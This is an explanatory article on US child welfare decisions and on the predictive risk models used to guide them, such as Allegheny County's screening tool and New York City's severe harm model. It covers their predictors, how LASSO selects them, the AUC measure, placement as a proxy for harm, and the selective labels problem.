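# Predictive risk models in child welfare: which predictors they use, and the case for a broader notion of risk

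## What decisions do child welfare agencies make, and where do risk scores enter?

In the United States, child welfare agencies are the state and county bodies that respond to reports of child abuse and neglect. They investigate families, offer them services and, with a court's approval, place children in foster care. Since the 1980s, researchers have built statistical tools to guide these decisions. The most recent are predictive risk models, which are fitted to an agency's past records and score a child's or family's risk of a future event, such as a new report or removal from home. A prominent example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), which Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used since August 2016 to help staff decide which hotline calls to investigate. Supporters argue that such a model lets staff base a decision on far more information than a worker could read unaided.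 Critics object, among other things, that the models include many details about parents and children but very few about the agency.

### From the hotline to a permanent home

States have the main public responsibility for child welfare, but they must follow federal rules to receive federal money, which helps explain why fifty different systems follow broadly the same sequence of decisions. State agencies spent more than $34.3 billion on child welfare in fiscal year 2022, over half of it from state and local funds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Child Welfare* (2026). The main source of national counts is *Child Maltreatment*, an annual report that the federal Children's Bureau compiles from state data. The January 2026 edition covers the fiscal year that ended in September 2024.

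A case usually starts with a call to a hotline. Professionals who meet the child through their work, such as teachers, police officers and doctors, made 70.9 percent of reports in 2023, according to the Children's Bureau's *Child Maltreatment 2023*. Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026) reports that agencies received about 4.365 million calls in 2024, or 59.3 for every 1,000 children. The total is an estimate because a few states do not report the calls they turn away. The source is a commentary on the latest federal edition, from a blog critical of efforts to shrink the agencies' role.

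The agency next decides whether to investigate, a step called screening. A worker screens a call out if it alleges nothing that counts as maltreatment, gives too little information to act on, or belongs with another agency. Agencies screened in 47.1 percent of calls in 2024, down from 57.6 percent in 2017. Some of the states with larger declines attributed them to centralized intake or new screening tools, and Child Welfare Monitor suspects that a change in the political climate also contributed. Workers usually screen calls out based on one conversation and whatever records they have time to check. The Congressional Research Service counted 7.7 million children in the 2024 allegations, and agencies investigated or otherwise responded for 3.0 million of them.

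In an investigation, a caseworker normally visits the home, talks to the child and the parents, and decides whether maltreatment occurred. A formal finding that it did is called a substantiation. *Updated Trends in Child Maltreatment, 2024* (Finkelhor, Saito and Jones, 2026) gives the standard for this finding as a "preponderance of evidence", which means more likely than not. Many states also offer an alternative response, in which a worker assesses the family and offers services without deciding whether maltreatment occurred. Among children who received either kind of response in 2024, agencies substantiated maltreatment for 15.8 percent and did not substantiate it for 56.2 percent. Another 13.9 percent went through alternative response, and most of the rest were children who were not the subject of any allegation, typically siblings in the same home.

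Altogether, agencies found 532,228 children to be victims, or 7.2 in every 1,000. These figures depend on states' rules as well as on how much maltreatment occurs. New Jersey recorded 1.2 victims per 1,000 children and Maine 15.4, but Child Welfare Monitor doubts that Maine really has more than ten times as much maltreatment. Finkelhor and colleagues warn against comparing state rates directly, since states define and investigate abuse differently.

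Most of this caseload is neglect, which means a failure to provide food, supervision, medical care or a safe place to live. Workers and models therefore assess such failures more often than assaults. The Child Welfare League of America's fact sheet *The Nation's Children* (2026) puts neglect at 65.4 percent of the maltreatment that agencies recorded in 2024, physical abuse at 15.7 percent and sexual abuse at 7.7 percent. The National Criminal Justice Training Center's *National Child Abuse Prevention Month* (2026) gives 63 percent for neglect, counting a child again for each new finding. Finkelhor and colleagues report that since 1993 substantiated sexual abuse has fallen by 70 percent and physical abuse by 63 percent, but neglect by only 31 percent. They suggest that neglect has had less attention from policymakers, or that newer categories of neglect, such as drug-affected babies, have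 hidden a decline in the older ones.

Children can receive services even when an agency does not substantiate maltreatment. After responding to reports in 2024, agencies provided services to 296,738 children they had found to be victims and 583,698 they had not found to be victims, according to CWLA. An estimated 84 percent of the children who received services did so while living at home, according to the Congressional Research Service.

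The remainder were in foster care. Placement means removing a child from home to live with relatives, with an unrelated foster family or in an institution. *The AFCARS Dashboard*, the Children's Bureau's summary of federal foster care data, gives a preliminary count of 175,008 children who entered care in fiscal year 2025. The 2024 count was slightly lower, at 172,600, but it didn't include Washington State, so the difference doesn't indicate a real rise. The 2024 entries equal about one for every seventeen children whom agencies investigated that year, though some children enter care by other routes. Neglect was a factor in 55 percent of the 2025 entries, a caretaker's drug use in 29 percent, physical abuse in 13 percent and inadequate housing in 10 percent. More than one factor can be recorded for the same child.

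Removing a child from home involves the courts. Before an agency can use federal foster care money for a child, a judge must typically find that staying at home would be contrary to the child's welfare and that the agency made reasonable efforts to prevent the placement. Federal law then requires a review at least every six months and a hearing on the child's long-term plan within about a year.

After placing a child in care, the agency first tries to return the child to the parents, which is called reunification. This was the plan for 60 percent of children as they entered care in 2025. If reunification fails, the agency looks for adoptive parents or a legal guardian. Adoption requires ending the birth parents' legal rights, while guardianship usually leaves some in place. On 30 September 2025 there were 331,747 children in care, and 46,308 of them had no parent with legal rights. Of the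 169,927 children who left care during the year, 46 percent were reunified, 26 percent were adopted, 10 percent went to guardians, 6 percent went to live with a relative and 9 percent grew too old for the system. More than a third of those who left had spent over two years in care.

### Checklists, actuarial tools and predictive risk models

Workers make all these decisions quickly and with partial knowledge, and agencies have long given them written aids. The simplest is an expert-consensus checklist, which lists warning signs that experienced practitioners and researchers have agreed on. A worker rates the family on each sign, and the ratings inform the decision. Agencies can use such a checklist even if no one has tested its items against what later happened to families.

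Developers choose the items in an actuarial tool statistically. They follow past cases to find which recorded facts most often accompanied a later event, such as a new substantiated report, then keep the strongest predictors and assign points to each. A worker fills in a short form and adds up the points, and the total places the family in a band such as low, moderate or high risk. The main tool of this type is the risk assessment in Structured Decision Making, a suite of instruments for different stages of a case.

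The suite's hotline instrument compares a caller's allegations with the state's criteria for accepting a report, so it is not actuarial. Kentucky uses this instrument. The Legislative Research Commission's *Screening Of Child Maltreatment Claims In Kentucky*, which the state's legislators adopted in October 2026, lists the steps: pre-screening, automatic grounds for screening a call out, the allegations, a preliminary decision, consultation, a final decision and a response time. The commission also lists common critiques of Kentucky's intake process, including that it fails to link repeated reports and fails to distinguish neglect from poverty.

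A predictive risk model addresses the complaint about linking. Software finds the people named in a call, pulls their records from linked databases and calculates a score, without a worker filling in a form. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, Allegheny County's own account of the AFST, describes a model that uses a data warehouse of integrated public records to estimate how likely a child is to experience harm within two years. Call screeners and supervisors consider the score alongside their own experience when they choose between an investigation, a referral to services and some less intrusive support. The county justifies the tool partly by arguing that a screener would take far too long to go through the same records by hand.

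Automatic scoring limits what a worker can contribute to a risk score. A worker who fills in an actuarial form can report what she saw in the home that morning, but she can also adjust an answer to get the result she already thinks is right. She can do neither when software computes the score from stored records, although she may still disagree with the result. People have long disputed how much weight a worker's disagreement with an actuarial tool should carry, and the same dispute now applies to predictive models.

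Statistical tools need records in a consistent form, and for a long time few agencies had them. Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2020) examined 50 publications on such tools in *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms used within the U.S. Child Welfare* and traced the change to 1995. That year, the federal government launched the State Automated Child Welfare Information System, an initiative that funded electronic case management in the states. Participating states also had to report their data to the national databases that supply the counts above.

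Earlier attempts had been modest. In the late 1980s, researchers compared children in different kinds of placement using discriminant analysis, which finds the combination of measurements that best separates two groups. A program called PLACECON offered advice on placements as early as 1986. But the data were limited, and agencies did not collect them in a standard way. The number of regression models rose steeply after 1995, and machine learning reappeared around 2015. Of the 50 publications, 28 used some form of generalized linear model, the family of methods that includes ordinary regression. Predicting future maltreatment was the goal in 28 publications, and recommending a placement for a child was the goal in 15. Risk scores are thus most visible in screening, but they can also inform placement decisions.

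The state systems were meant to manage cases and satisfy federal reporting rules, so they contained the fields those jobs required. Developers who later wanted to predict an outcome had to work with the same fields.

### How a model turns records into a score

Suppose an agency wants to predict which hotline calls will lead to a child's placement within two years. Developers gather past calls that are at least two years old. For each call, they assemble the *predictors*, which are the facts on record when the call came in, and the *target outcome*, which is whether a placement followed within two years. Placement is also a *proxy outcome* here, a recorded event used in place of harm to the child, which no database records directly.

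A fitting procedure then gives each predictor a *weight*. It tries a set of weights, compares the predictions they yield with what happened, and adjusts them until the predictions match the past cases as closely as possible. In logistic regression, a common choice, the model adds up the weighted predictors and converts the sum *z* into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−z). An invented model with two predictors might be:

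z = −3 + 0.5 × (number of earlier reports) + 0.8 × (1 if the child is under one year old, otherwise 0)

For an eight-year-old with no earlier reports, z is −3 and the probability is about 5 percent. For a baby in a family with four earlier reports, z is −0.2 and the probability is about 45 percent. That probability, or a ranking derived from it, is the *score*. Real models have many more predictors, and some machine-learning methods replace the single sum with a large number of branching rules, but they also combine predictors into a score. Developers test the model on past cases they did not use to fit it, because a model can closely match the cases it was fitted to and still predict new ones poorly.

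A weight reflects only an association in past case records. The 0.5 in the example does not mean that a report endangers a child, or that a family would become safer if neighbors stopped reporting it.

The usual measure of a model's performance is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5, and ranking every case with the outcome above every case without it gives an AUC of 1. Five invented cases show the calculation.

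| Case | Score | Placed within two years? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | Yes |
| B | 0.70 | No |
| C | 0.60 | Yes |
| D | 0.30 | No |
| E | 0.10 | No |

Two children were placed and three were not, which makes six pairs of one placed and one unplaced child. Case A outscores B, D and E. Case C outscores D and E but falls below B. The model therefore orders five pairs of the six correctly, and its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. (A tie would count as half.)

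The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score in the table leaves it at 0.83, though the probabilities are now quite different. It also can't be used on its own to tell how many high-scoring families will go on to have the outcome. If the table had ten copies of each unplaced child, placement would be rare, as it is in practice, and the AUC would still be 0.83. But an agency that investigated everyone with a score above 0.5 would then investigate twelve families instead of three to find two placements. Finally, the AUC measures agreement with the target outcome that the developers chose. If agencies place some children who were in no danger and miss others who were, a model can get a high AUC by reproducing both errors.

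A predictive risk model can use only what someone has recorded. The Children's Bureau's foster care data list 31 circumstances that may accompany a child's entry into care. Nearly all describe the child, the parents or the home, such as drug use, a behavior problem, a parent in jail or bad housing. Two concern poor access to medical or mental health services. None describes a problem at the agency, such as a caseworker quitting halfway through a case or a promised service never starting. The focus on the home is natural in a record of why a child entered care, but a developer who trains a model on such records will produce a score in which all the danger comes from families and the agency appears only as the remedy. This raises the question of whose characteristics and actions should count as "risk."

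## Which predictors have the models used?

Developers of risk models have mostly used facts about the child and the birth parents. The broadest evidence is a review of 50 publications by Saxena and colleagues, which describes the field as of 2020. They searched five digital libraries with no date limit, pairing terms such as "foster care" with terms such as "regression" and "machine learning", then followed up the references in what they found. They kept a publication only if it discussed methods, predictors and outcomes in technical detail and was either peer-reviewed or an agency's own report. Forty of the 50 came from social science venues, three from computer science and seven from agencies and non-profits. Twenty-seven described an existing system and 23 proposed a new one.

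Most of the tools had more than a hundred predictors, so the reviewers sorted the predictors into 16 kinds and recorded which kinds each publication used. The first author coded every publication, and the co-authors helped settle the ambiguous cases. For the 28 publications that predicted future maltreatment, the counts were:

| Kind of predictor | Publications using it (of 28) |
|---|---|
| Child's traumatic experiences, such as abuse or family violence | 15 |
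| Birth parents' needs and risky behavior | 15 |
| Child demographics | 8 |
| Child's behavioral and emotional needs | 7 |
| Child's risk behaviors, such as self-harm | 7 |
| Birth parents' demographics | 5 |
| Child's strengths | 3 |
| Child's day-to-day functioning | 3 |
| Child's earlier involvement with child welfare | 2 |
| Child's suicide risk | 2 |
| Agency characteristics | 0 |
| Caseworker characteristics | 0 |
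| Foster parents (four kinds) | 0 |

(The review's text and tables disagree in places, for instance on whether 15 or 20 publications recommended placements. The tables agree with one another.)

The agency and caseworker rows cover *agency factors*, which are features of the agency and its workers, such as caseload, turnover and training. The review calls them "systemic". Of the 50 publications, two used agency characteristics, such as location and staffing vacancies, and one used caseworker characteristics, such as caseload and training. All three entries belong to research on what makes a placement succeed. None of the 28 risk assessment publications used agency factors to score a family.

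The purpose of a tool seems to explain some of these differences. Of the 15 publications on recommending a placement, 5 used the child's strengths and 10 used day-to-day functioning. Both shares are much higher than in risk assessment. So agencies recorded some favorable facts about children, but the developers of risk models mostly left them out.

These counts are rough, and they don't show how many predictors of each kind a tool used or how much weight each one had. Seven of the 50 publications discuss Structured Decision Making and six discuss a placement algorithm called CANS, so the totals partly reflect which tools researchers chose to write about. The figure of 2 for earlier involvement with child welfare also looks too low compared with the models described below, perhaps because the coders counted a record of past abuse as a traumatic experience. The zeros for agency factors are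 harder to explain this way, because a caseload would hardly fit any other category in the coding scheme.

Since the 2020 review's inventory of predictors, reviews have mostly asked other questions. *Algorithmic-Assisted Decision-Making Tools in Child Welfare Practice* (2025), a systematic review in *Research on Social Work Practice*, focuses on fairness, equity and ethics, and on what agencies need to introduce such tools successfully. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) deals more directly with predictors. It reports that research in human-computer interaction has consistently found that the tools focus on a family's deficits and neglect its strengths. It also cites a finding that tools used a family's cooperativeness with caseworkers to predict maltreatment, when the same information could have helped assess whether the agency's interventions were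 working.

### The inputs of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool

The AFST is unusually well documented. Allegheny County's 2019 methodology report lists every variable in Version 2, which replaced the original model after November 2018. For each child named in a call, the developers assembled 451 candidate variables from child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, behavioral health and birth records. A statistical procedure called LASSO, explained below, kept 126 of them. Sorted by subject, the 126 are:

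| Subject | Variables | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Past child welfare contact | 31 | Child's referrals in the past 90, 365 and 548 days; earlier case openings; placements |
| People named in the call | 28 | Child under one year old; number of parents aged 13 to 19; no identified parent |
| Birth record | 20 | Mother's education; smoking before pregnancy; Medicaid paid for the delivery |
| Allegations in the current call | 14 | Neglect; caregiver substance abuse; inadequate home; truancy |
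| County jail | 13 | Months a parent spent in jail in the past year |
| Juvenile probation | 12 | Alleged perpetrator was ever on juvenile probation |
| Poverty rate | 4 | Rate above 30 percent |
| Behavioral health services | 3 | Parent has no history of services |
| Time of the call | 1 | Call came in the morning |

Except for whether the call came in the morning, these variables all describe the people named in the call, their surroundings or what the caller alleged. Some record agency decisions, such as opening a case or placing a child, but they enter the model as part of the family's history. No variable records the investigators' caseload that week or whether the family had ever received the services it was offered.

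A few of the variables, such as a mother's college degree or private health insurance, could count in a family's favor. But they mostly indicate income and class, so they are hardly strengths in the sense that social workers use the word. The county supplies the weights on request but doesn't print them in the report, so the table doesn't show which variables influence the score most. The 31 variables on past contact, for example, make up a quarter of the list but may account for much more or less than a quarter of the score.

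The inputs changed considerably after Version 1. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the developers of the original tool analyzed 800 features for nearly 77,000 referrals. Version 1 used records of public benefits, such as cash assistance and food stamps. The developers left these out of Version 2 because the records had changed and no longer matched the data used to build the model. They also dropped most of the behavioral health variables because the diagnostic categories had changed and they could not reconcile the old ones with the new. They planned to restore some of these variables, redefined by type and severity of service.

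Version 2 added birth records and the allegations themselves as predictors. Version 1 had not used the allegations, although call screeners had often relied on them above everything else. The developers suspected that this omission had made the scores less credible to staff. They also stopped predicting repeat calls and trained Version 2 to predict only court-ordered placement.

Much less is public about Version 3's inputs. The department's 2024 summary plots Version 3 scores for calls from July 2019 onward and confirms that the later versions predict only removal, but its description of the tool gives no new list of variables. The Version 2 list is therefore the best guide to what the AFST uses, though some of it is probably out of date.

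### How LASSO chooses among candidates

LASSO stands for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator". It is a way of fitting a regression that also decides which predictors to leave out. To the usual prediction error it adds a charge for using weights at all, and it minimizes the total:

prediction error + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

where w₁ to wₙ are the weights of the *n* candidate predictors, the vertical bars mean that the sign is ignored, and λ (lambda) sets the size of the charge. Suppose a predictor's weight is zero. Raising it slightly reduces the prediction error by some amount and increases the charge by λ times the change in weight. If the charge is larger, the weight stays at exactly zero and the predictor drops out of the model.

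In the simplest case, linear regression with uncorrelated predictors on the same scale, LASSO moves every weight toward zero by the same amount, stopping at zero. If ordinary regression would give three predictors weights of 0.50, −0.30 and 0.05, and the amount is 0.10, LASSO gives them 0.40, −0.20 and 0. The AFST uses LASSO with logistic regression, where the calculation is more complicated but the principle is the same.

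A larger λ leaves fewer predictors. The AFST's developers used ten-fold cross-validation to choose λ. They divided the training cases into ten parts, fitted the model on nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had served once as the test. They then kept the value with the best AUC.

On cases held back from training, the LASSO model had an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.64 for a plain logistic regression. The plain regression probably fit its training cases too closely because it had hundreds of overlapping candidate predictors. Random forest and XGBoost, more complex methods that combine many decision trees, also reached about 0.76. The developers preferred LASSO partly because a single set of weights is easier to install and debug.

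LASSO selects predictors by how much they add to a particular prediction, given the other candidates. It may drop an important variable if another carries nearly the same information, and it can select only from the variables the developers include. The county describes the 451 candidates as characteristics of the child, the family, the referral and the alleged perpetrator. The procedure therefore never tested agency factors, so their absence from the 126 selected predictors is not evidence that they fail to predict harm.

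### Hello Baby and New York City

Allegheny County's second model is for Hello Baby, a program the county launched in September 2020 to offer voluntary support to families with newborns. The model identifies the families to whom the county will offer the most help. Parents can opt out of being scored. In *Implementing the Hello Baby Prevention Program in Allegheny County*, Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and Benavides-Prado (2020) describe starting with 459 candidate features for 52,520 births and ending with 59.

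The candidate predictors came from birth, child welfare, jail, court, homelessness services, assisted housing and juvenile probation records. The final 59 include the baby's birthweight, the mother's age and education, smoking during pregnancy, months with an active court case and nights in a homeless shelter. Seventeen concern the parents' past contact with child welfare. One of these counts the reports that named the mother as a victim when she was a child but that the agency screened out without investigating.

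LASSO kept none of the 10 jail features or the 20 juvenile probation features, probably because the 120 court features already contained most of what those records could add. Vaithianathan and colleagues warn against interpreting the weights one at a time. If no father is identified, for example, every feature about the father becomes zero, so the effect of a missing father is spread over many weights.

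The Hello Baby team also excluded behavioral health records on principle, because the county held them only for people on public insurance and a model trained on them might be biased. The same concern may apply to the AFST, which kept a variable for parents with no behavioral health history. If the county's records have the same gap there, a parent whose private insurer had paid for years of treatment would appear to have no history. The Hello Baby team didn't apply the principle strictly, since its final list includes months in public housing, which are recorded only for public housing tenants.

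The team tested race as a predictor and dropped it because it did not improve the predictions and community members objected. The AFST's list contains no variable for race either. New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) uses a model to rank open investigations by the likelihood of severe harm, so that a special team can review the highest-ranked cases. *Using Predictive Analytics to Inform Child Welfare Preventive Services* (Weiner and Chor, 2019) described a version with about 200 predictors, including the child's race, 23 types of allegation, 19 safety factors, the ages of siblings and the family's community district.

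By the time of an internal audit, the model had 279 variables and no longer used race explicitly. The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025) made the audit public. In the audit, ACS acknowledged that some variables, such as geography, might partly stand in for race. Washington reached a similar conclusion about zip code, service use and case history in *Calculated Risks* (2026), after examining more than 1,200 pages of documents on the model. The 279 variables also included the mother's age, a caretaker's physical and mental health, and the number and length of earlier calls about the child. Defector's *New York’s Use Of AI For Family Policing Summarizes The Last 30* (2026) also lists the condition of the home, the family's "financial resource management" and whether a parent was abused as a child.

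Unlike a jail record, an assessment of how a family manages money is a judgment. It probably comes from the risk assessment forms that caseworkers complete during an investigation, since Weiner and Chor listed questions from those forms among their refinements to the model. A hotline model like the AFST can't use an investigator's findings because it runs before anyone has visited the home. The New York model runs several days into an investigation, so it can use what the caseworker has seen, but any bias in the caseworker's assessment also enters the model.

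ACS has since retrained the model. The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) reports a training set of about 815,000 observations from investigations closed between 2012 and 2022. It describes the inputs as ACS's own administrative records on past and current child welfare involvement but does not list the variables, so the figure of 279 may apply only to the earlier version.

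### Why hundreds of variables can be a narrow set

Saxena and colleagues repeat a criticism that risk models use a "narrow set of predictors". The criticism is about what the variables describe. A model with 279 predictors can still be narrow in this sense, because many of them record the same fact over different periods or for different people. For example, the five jail features that Hello Baby's developers prepared for each mother all count months with a jail booking: in the last year, in the last two years, in the last three, ever, and at the time of the birth. This detail may help the model distinguish an old problem from a current one, but it doesn't widen the range of causes that the predictors cover. A child who was harmed because a worker had too many cases to visit in time would look the same in these data as a child harmed for some other reason.

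The range of predictors is narrow mainly because agencies store their records by client. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) reported that Allegheny County's data warehouse held more than 640 million records on about a million people, from 29 human service program areas. A warehouse organized this way can supply a parent's history almost instantly, but it is much less likely to include a caseworker's training or the length of a waiting list.

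Even client records can be hard to collect across a wide area. *Better Together* (2025), a field experiment with a screening tool in Colorado, describes a model trained on roughly 500,000 child-referrals from across the state. Statewide data gave the developers more cases but fewer features than one county's data would have. The tool still had several hundred features, and its developers reported that most of its predictive power came from the household's past involvement with child protection.

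The choice of predictors also depends on how easily information can be counted. Thirty of the 50 publications in the 2020 review used psychometric scales, which are questionnaires that turn a worker's assessment of a child or parent into a number. Workers complete them early in a case, so the numbers are soon available to a model. A worker's explanation of why a mother missed three appointments is harder to use because it exists only as text. Data also have to keep arriving in the same form, as the AFST's developers found when they lost the benefits records and most of the behavioral health variables.

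Call screeners also have limited time. Those in Allegheny County make more than 80 decisions a day, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a study of the AFST, reports that they have hundreds of data elements available. The county points out that a form filled in by hand must be short and may therefore omit important risk factors. Software doesn't have this limit. The AFST is broad compared with a paper form but narrow compared with everything that might affect a child's safety, which is the standard its critics use.

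There is also a sound technical reason to leave some agency factors out of a hotline model. The agency has usually not chosen an investigator when the software calculates the score, so nobody can enter the investigator's caseload or experience. A factor shared by the whole agency, such as this month's turnover, is the same for every family reported that day, so it can't help rank one above another. These reasons are weaker once an investigation is open, because a model could then use the assigned worker's caseload, which will differ between families.

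New York City shows that missing data can't be the whole explanation. Since July 2024, ACS has used a separate tool to forecast each borough's caseload up to a year ahead. It uses the forecasts to decide where to send new child protection workers. The same division runs this tool and the severe harm model. ACS thus has usable figures on how busy its offices are, but the official description of the severe harm model does not mention them among its inputs. A borough forecast is a crude measure, and nobody has shown that adding it would improve the model's predictions, but ACS could test this with data it already holds.

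More variables do not guarantee better predictions, even when researchers choose them carefully. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (2026) reports poor predictions of people's life outcomes from more than 15,000 features, which were gathered from birth to age nine and reflected what researchers had thought worth measuring. That survey was not a child welfare database, so the comparison is loose, but it is a reason not to assume that agency factors would make the scores much more accurate. The better argument for including them may be that they would change what the agency looks at when a family's risk is high.

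Saxena and colleagues also object to some of the predictors that developers do use. They write that several risk models include severity of abuse because it is easy to quantify, despite "little to no indication" that it is related to whether abuse recurs. If true, this would be a serious criticism of tools meant to predict recurrence. But the review cites only one paper for the claim, by Michael Camasso and Radha Jagannathan in 2000, and doesn't give any figures from it or describe the families studied. That is too little evidence to settle the question for models built since then.

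Severity could be worth recording even if it did not predict recurrence. A worker deciding how quickly to visit needs to know how badly the child might be hurt, as well as how likely the abuse is to happen again. The objection applies most to consensus checklists, where an item can remain for years because it seems obviously relevant. LASSO would tend to discard an item that did not improve the prediction, but the AFST predicts placement. Judges and caseworkers may well consider severity when deciding whether to remove a child, and in that case LASSO would keep the item even if it had no connection with future abuse.

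## What outcome do the scores predict?

No database records maltreatment itself, so developers have to choose a target outcome from what people did when they suspected it, such as a teacher calling the hotline, a caseworker substantiating the report, or a judge ordering a placement. Each depends partly on the danger to the child and partly on how people responded to it. The AFST now predicts placement, so two children in equal danger can get different scores if agencies and courts tend to treat their families differently.

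### Why the AFST predicts placement

The AFST's developers explained their original choice of outcome in a methodology report, the first part of Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). They could not use substantiation, the obvious candidate, because Pennsylvania classes most calls as "general protective services", a category that mainly covers neglect, and they found that substantiation had no very meaningful definition for these calls.

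Other developers have used substantiation as the outcome. *Injury and Mortality Among Children Identified as at High Risk of Maltreatment* describes a New Zealand model that predicts whether child protection workers will substantiate maltreatment of a newborn. But an agency's failure to substantiate a report is weak evidence that the child is safe. *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity* cites research in which unsubstantiated reports were highly predictive of later substantiated reports, fatal injuries and emergency visits.

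Deaths and near-deaths are much more objective, but they are rare. The developers found only 21 children who died or nearly died from maltreatment more than 50 days after a call about them between April 2010 and February 2015. (Screeners had screened out ten of the 21 calls.) Twenty-one cases are too few to fit a model with dozens of predictors.

New reports and placements were common enough, and Version 1 had a model for each. One predicted whether a child would be the subject of another call within two years if the agency screened out the first, which is called a re-referral. The other predicted placement within two years if the agency screened the call in. The idea was that a good screen-out is a call that nobody needs to repeat, and a good screen-in is one that reaches a family with serious problems. The past rates for children in calls between March 2010 and April 2014 were:

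| First decision | Re-referred within two years | Placed within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Screened in | 45% | 13% |
| Screened out | 53% | 5% |

The developers acknowledged that the placement rates are hard to interpret. If an investigation prevents harm, screened-in children should have fewer placements than screened-out children. But if many placements are unavoidable and good screeners find those children early, screened-in children should have more. They did have more, but this could also be because being investigated makes removal more likely, whatever the danger to the child.

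Version 2 dropped the re-referral model. The screen in Version 1 showed only the higher of the two scores, so a child with a modest placement score could still appear high-risk because another call was likely. Allegheny County's methodology report for Version 2 gives several reasons for the change. A high re-referral score could reflect a custody dispute or another situation where people keep calling about the same problem. Reporting was also the most racially disproportionate stage of the process, so a model of future reports tended to overrepresent Black children. Call screeners found that calls with high re-referral scores often didn't seem to need an investigation. When the developers compared both scores with hospital records of injuries, the re-referral scores added nothing to the placement scores.

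These are good reasons to prefer placement. A single angry relative can cause a re-referral, but a placement usually requires a caseworker, a supervisor and a judge to agree that the child can't stay at home. But placement also depends more on the agency's own judgment. The change also removed the only model of the two that dealt with children the agency left alone, which matters for estimating *counterfactual risk*, the risk to a child if the agency does nothing.

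### "Harm" and placement

The AFST predicts the risk of a court-ordered removal within two years if the agency screens the child in, according to *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026), which gives the most exact description. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan led the tool's development. Allegheny County has described the score in several ways. An older description on a county web page says that a higher score means a greater chance of future out-of-home placement, and a 2024 summary from the county's Department of Human Services refers to safety issues so significant that a judge will order the child's removal. Both are closer to what the model does than the county's current web page, which describes the score as an estimate of "the likelihood of a child experiencing harm within two years".

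The score is also a rank rather than a probability. It runs from 1 to 20, and each point covers about 5 percent of the children in past calls, ordered by their predicted chance of placement. In the cases the developers held back for testing Version 2, about 55 percent of children with a score of 20 were placed within two years. This helps check how well the model predicts placement, but it can't show how many of those children would have come to harm at home, or how many children with a score of 5 came to harm there.

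The county could reply that a judge orders a removal only when a child is in serious danger, so the two words describe nearly the same thing. That would be right if courts removed every child in serious danger and no others. To see what happens otherwise, it helps to split the probability of removal into two parts:

P(removal) = P(harm) × P(removal if harm) + P(no harm) × P(removal if no harm)

Here "harm" means serious harm to the child at home. The first product covers children who come to harm and whom the agency removes, and the second covers children it removes who would not have come to harm. A model trained on placements estimates the sum of the two, but a screener who reads the score as a measure of danger wants to know only P(harm).

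Suppose that two families each have a 10 percent chance of serious harm. Caseworkers, clinics and a probation officer see the first family every week. The agency would remove the child 60 percent of the time if there were harm, and 5 percent of the time if there were none. Few officials ever see the second family, so its rates are 30 percent and 1 percent. (All these numbers are invented.)

| | Removal after harm | Removal without harm | Total |
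|---|---|---|---|
| Closely watched family | 0.10 × 0.60 = 6.0% | 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5% | 10.5% |
| Other family | 0.10 × 0.30 = 3.0% | 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.9% | 3.9% |

The closely watched family is 2.7 times as likely to have its child removed, although the children in both families are in equal danger. The other family would need about a 33 percent chance of serious harm to reach the same 10.5 percent chance of removal at its own removal rates. Even a model that predicted removal perfectly would wrongly rank the child in the closely watched family as being in more danger.

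Of the 6.6-point gap between the families, 3.6 points come from removals where there was no harm, and 3.0 come from the agency noticing real harm more often in the first home. Better detection helps the first child, but it makes the second child look safer than she is. Using placement as a proxy for harm can therefore lead an agency to overlook danger in families it rarely sees and overstate danger in families it knows well.

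Some evidence suggests that removal rates differ in this way. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite a Michigan study by Baron and colleagues, which found that calls involving Black children were 55 percent more likely to lead to foster care than calls involving white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. Researchers can't observe that potential directly either, so the figure depends on how they estimated it. A score reflects such a difference only if the predictors can distinguish the families concerned. The AFST does not use race, but its many variables on jail, probation and earlier child welfare contact could plausibly identify families that officials watch closely. If closer scrutiny were unrelated to the predictors, it would make the predictions less accurate without raising one group's scores above another's.

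The same proxy can affect how researchers judge the tool. To count a screener's mistakes, Rittenhouse and colleagues treat a screened-out call as a false negative if the agency places a child from that call within six months. They count a screened-in call with no placement in that time as a false positive, but because an investigation may help a child who is never placed, they also use a definition based on substantiation. Either way, if caseworkers are too quick to remove children from certain families, investigating those families will look like a correct decision.

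### Learning only from investigated families

To build Version 2, the developers assembled 82,211 records, each for one child in one call. They trained and tested the model on only the 45,801 records in which the agency had screened the child in. But call screeners use the tool on all the calls they have discretion over, including the kinds they used to screen out. This creates a *selective labels* problem, in which past decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. For example, if a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether that person would have committed a crime on bail.

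De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, express the difference in symbols. Let *X* be the recorded facts, let *Y* = 1 mean a placement, and let *D* = 1 mean a decision to investigate. A screener wants P(*Y* = 1 | *X*), the probability of placement for any call with those facts. A model trained on investigated calls estimates P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *D* = 1), the probability for calls with those facts that a screener chose to investigate.

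The two can differ because screeners have information that is not in the database. Suppose two calls concern families with identical records. One caller describes a bruise in detail, and the screener sends an investigator. The other caller is vague, and the screener closes the call. If the model is trained only on calls like the first, it will assign both families the first family's risk. Version 2 reduced this problem by including the type of allegation, but a category such as "physical maltreatment" still leaves out most of what a caller says.

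(The county does know whether screened-out children entered care later, and about 5 percent did. What it can't know is whether an investigation at the time of the call would have led to a placement.)

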